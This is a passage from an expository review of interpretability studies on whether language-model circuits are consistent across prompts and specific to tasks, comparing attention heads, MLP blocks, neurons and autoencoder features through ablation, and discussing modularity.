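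Faithfulness scores from tests between tasks can exaggerate reuse. The copy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 on swap, but swapping leaves the middle of the string unchanged, so copying gets most of a long string right. At the positions where the two operations give different outputs, the copy circuit's faithfulness was 0.01.

Mondorf and colleagues also combined pairs of circuits by keeping every coordinate that appears in either mask. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit can do echo alone, but their combination was 78% accurate. The combined swap and reverse circuits scored only 33% on shift and 45% on reversal, although the reverse circuit alone scored up to 96% on reversal. The echo result suggests that the operations are built from reusable parts, but a combined circuit also leaves more of the model working, which may account for some of the gain. Adding random coordinates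 to the repeat circuit, as many as the reverse circuit adds, would show how much.

### Consistency and specificity in five models

If similar tasks share components, the tasks may share an algorithm, or every task may need those components. Li and Subramani designed their study to separate these possibilities. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the Mary and John task, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a multiple-choice science exam. They tested two versions each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, along with Qwen3-4B.

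For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit $S$ contains the units that appear in at least half of these prompt circuits. To measure consistency, they calculated how much of each prompt circuit $C_i$ the task circuit covers, averaged over $n$ prompts:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If a prompt circuit has 70 components and 56 of them are in the task circuit, the reuse for that prompt is 80%.

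They did all this for two kinds of unit, components and MLP neurons, and scored the units with both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). Reuse in the table is a median over models and tasks, and the other rows are averages.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse within a task | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
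| Gap with zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Gap with mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Different prompts for the same task mostly use the same attention heads and MLP blocks, but these component circuits are not specific to the task. Ablating another task's circuit harms performance on a task about as much as ablating its own.

RelP's average gap was slightly larger, at 5.4 points, but almost all of it came from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points each. The gaps in the other three models were within about one point of zero. RelP's component circuits also had an average necessity of only 0.11, so ablating them did barely more damage than ablating random sets. If ablating a circuit does so little extra damage to its own task, the circuit can hardly be specific to that task, and a small gap here is weak evidence that tasks share a mechanism.

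Neuron circuits, by contrast, are much more specific, but they contain only a small part of the neurons in any one prompt's circuit. In Gemma-2-2B, a prompt circuit has about 24,000 neurons, while the average task circuit has about 2,200.

Differences in circuit size don't seem to explain the neuron gap. Task circuits in Gemma-2-2B range from 173 neurons for the hard ARC questions to almost 7,000 for the colour questions. Ablating the 173 neurons for the hard ARC questions removed more than half of the model's accuracy on them. Ablating another task's circuit removed roughly 30%, even though those circuits have about 2,600 neurons on average.

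Consistency can change during training. Li and Subramani followed component circuits through the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B, using a stricter rule that a component must appear in 95% of a task's prompt circuits. Reuse was 44% to 67% within the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined, mostly to below 20%. They tracked only one model, and it could barely do most of the tasks for much of its training.

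### Addition and the Mary and John task

A few tasks differ from the averages. To look for specific components inside the overlapping circuits, Li and Subramani divided each pair of component circuits into a shared part and the parts found in only one of them. They counted a component as part of a task's circuit only if it appeared in the circuits for all 1,000 of that task's prompts. Ablating one part at a time leaves the rest of the model working, so it is less likely to destroy every ability at once.

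For five of the six tasks, ablating the shared part did the most damage, and ablating the exclusive components harmed other tasks at least about as much as their own. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy, compared with an average of 25% on the other tasks. So even whole heads and MLP blocks can be specific to a task.

When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models. In both Gemma models, it contained just two MLP blocks, which rarely appeared in the other tasks' circuits. When the limit was 10%, the addition circuit included many more blocks that the other tasks also needed, so it was no longer specific to addition.

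The neuron circuit for the Mary and John task is an exception. It had no specificity gap because ablating it left accuracy on that task unchanged. Logic was also uninformative in Gemma-2-2B, because the model scored only 51% on held-out questions with two possible answers, which left almost no accuracy above chance for ablation to remove.

### Would learned features do better?

Autoencoder features might be specific to one task and still recur across that task's prompts. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma-2-2B with public autoencoders for the residual stream after each of the model's 26 layers. They kept each autoencoder's error term fixed at its normal value, so only the features changed. For this test, they report the gap as a percentage of the model's accuracy on each task.

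| Units in Gemma-2-2B | Average reuse | Average units per circuit | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 9.4% | about 2,200 | 29.7% |
| Autoencoder features | 17.3% | 226 | 28.3% |
| Components | 91% or more | about 23 | −0.2% |

Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits and about as specific, but only slightly more consistent. Most of the improvement came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Autoencoders with four times as many features did not increase reuse on the three tasks Li and Subramani tried.

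Ablating individual features may also explain why ablating the Mary and John circuit does no damage. Accuracy stayed at 100% after ablating the 256 features that most prompts share, but ablating the top 10% of features for each prompt separately lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

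That explanation makes sense, because "Mary" and "Alice" probably have different features. But the second test also removed many more features, about 1,100 to 3,100 per prompt. Removing the top features of a different prompt would help separate the effect of choosing the right features from the effect of removing so many.

The example also shows a limit of requiring the same units to recur. A mechanism can follow one rule on every prompt but use different neurons for different names, and its circuit would then look inconsistent across prompts.

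### Why component circuits overlap

Some components probably do work that nearly every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that appear in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks, which might convert words into a more useful form or recall general knowledge. The other three are attention heads:

- Head 4.10 puts 76% of its attention on a marker at the start of the text, as idle heads often do.
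- Head 15.18 puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt. In the Mary and John task, 47% goes to the names, and in addition, 34% goes to the digits.
- Head 9.21 divides its attention between the starting marker and the body of the prompt, and pays unusually high attention to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

Head 15.18 seems to find the important words across different tasks. The only evidence is its attention pattern on 16 prompts per task, so it would be worth redirecting its attention to a different name or digit to see whether the answer changes to match. Merullo and colleagues did something similar with the inhibition heads, so their evidence for a shared mechanism is stronger than the overlap alone.

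Whole components may also be too coarse to separate tasks. An MLP block in Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons. If addition depended on 500 of them and the Mary and John task on a different 500, the block would appear in both circuits, and ablating it would damage both tasks. The neuron results support this explanation, since neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlap. Only the circuits for the two ARC sets clearly overlap, with a Jaccard index of 0.35 to 0.56. But the neuron analysis leaves out attention heads, so tasks with separate neurons could still depend on the same heads.

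The size and composition of the circuits also explain part of the overlap. In the Gemma models, a component circuit has about 23 components, about 22 of them MLP blocks, and each model has only 26 MLP blocks. Two random choices of 22 blocks from 26 would share about 19, giving the circuits a Jaccard index of nearly 0.7. The real circuits average about 0.8, so most of their overlap would occur even if the MLP blocks were random.

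This explanation works less well for Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 MLP blocks and 672 heads. A typical circuit in this model has about 20 blocks and 38 heads. Random circuits with that composition would have an index of about 0.16, while the real ones average about 0.35. The Llama and Qwen results are therefore more convincing evidence of sharing than the higher overlap in the Gemma models.

The scoring method also strongly affects which components end up in a circuit. For a single task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Changing the method therefore altered a circuit more than changing the task did. One likely reason is that EAP-IG gives MLP blocks high scores on every task. A researcher who compared circuits from a single method could easily mistake this bias for a property of the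 model.

The main contrast between components and neurons holds despite this problem. It appears with both scoring methods and both kinds of ablation, so it probably isn't an artefact of one of them. The exact amount of overlap is much less reliable.

The circuits for two tasks can also overlap because both tasks require the same kind of answer. The colour questions and both ARC sets all require the letter of an option as the answer. With RelP, component circuits for the colour questions and the ARC sets had an index of 0.46 to 0.86, far above the average for that method. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes the same difficulty. Its symbolic and natural-language tasks both end in "yes" or "no", so comparing them can't distinguish a shared way of combining evidence from a shared way of producing the answer. Asking for the answer in two formats would help,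 because components that matter for only one format are probably involved in the output.

Finally, reuse may help the model. Li and Subramani suggest that training may favour operations that apply to many tasks, such as retrieving a word from earlier in the prompt, because these help with tasks the model hasn't seen before. The inhibition and mover heads are a plausible example. On this view, a lack of specificity reflects how models work and needn't mean that the search failed. This remains a hypothesis, because none of the experiments on overlap measured whether models with more reuse generalise better.

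The best account probably combines these explanations. Some heads, such as the movers, seem to perform the same operation in several tasks. In MLP blocks, different tasks seem more likely to use partly different neurons within the same block, in addition to some general processing. A component circuit can't distinguish these cases, so finding the same block in two circuits is weak evidence that the tasks share an algorithm.

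### Other meanings of modularity

In network science, modularity is a property of the connections in a graph and has nothing to do with tasks. A graph is modular if its nodes form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. The usual score is

$$Q = \sum_{g} \left[\frac{L_g}{L} - \left(\frac{D_g}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

where $L$ is the total number of connections, $L_g$ is the number inside group $g$, and $D_g$ is the number of connection ends attached to nodes in $g$. The second term is the share of connections one would expect inside the group if the ends were joined at random.

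Two triangles joined by a single connection have seven connections in total. Each triangle contains three of these connections and has seven of the 14 connection ends, so the modularity score is 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²), or about 0.36.

A high score doesn't show that the groups handle separate tasks. If addition and the Mary and John task each needed both triangles, damaging either triangle would harm both tasks. Conversely, two tasks could use different nodes within one densely connected group.

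Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, use this kind of grouping to search for circuits. They cluster a graph of transcoder features so that connections between groups are weak, then search the promising groups in more detail. For the task of computing the remainder after dividing a sum by 113, they report circuits of 49 to 347 nodes that preserve 91% of the behaviour. This indicates that the circuits are fairly small and sufficient, but does not show whether ablating one would leave performance on other tasks intact. Their method omits attention heads, and they acknowledge that validating circuits by ablation is partly circular when ablation also helped to find them.

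Developers can also try to make a model modular during training, for example by penalising connections between groups of units or by letting each task update only some of the weights. Success would show that a transformer can have separate circuits, but not that ordinary training produces them. The closest result so far is about sparsity. The circuits in Gao and colleagues' sparse-weight models were about 16 times smaller than those in comparable dense models, but smaller circuits can still share units, as in the invented model with three shared heads. To find out whether sparse training also makes circuits modular, someone would have to ablate each task's circuit and measure the damage to the other tasks.
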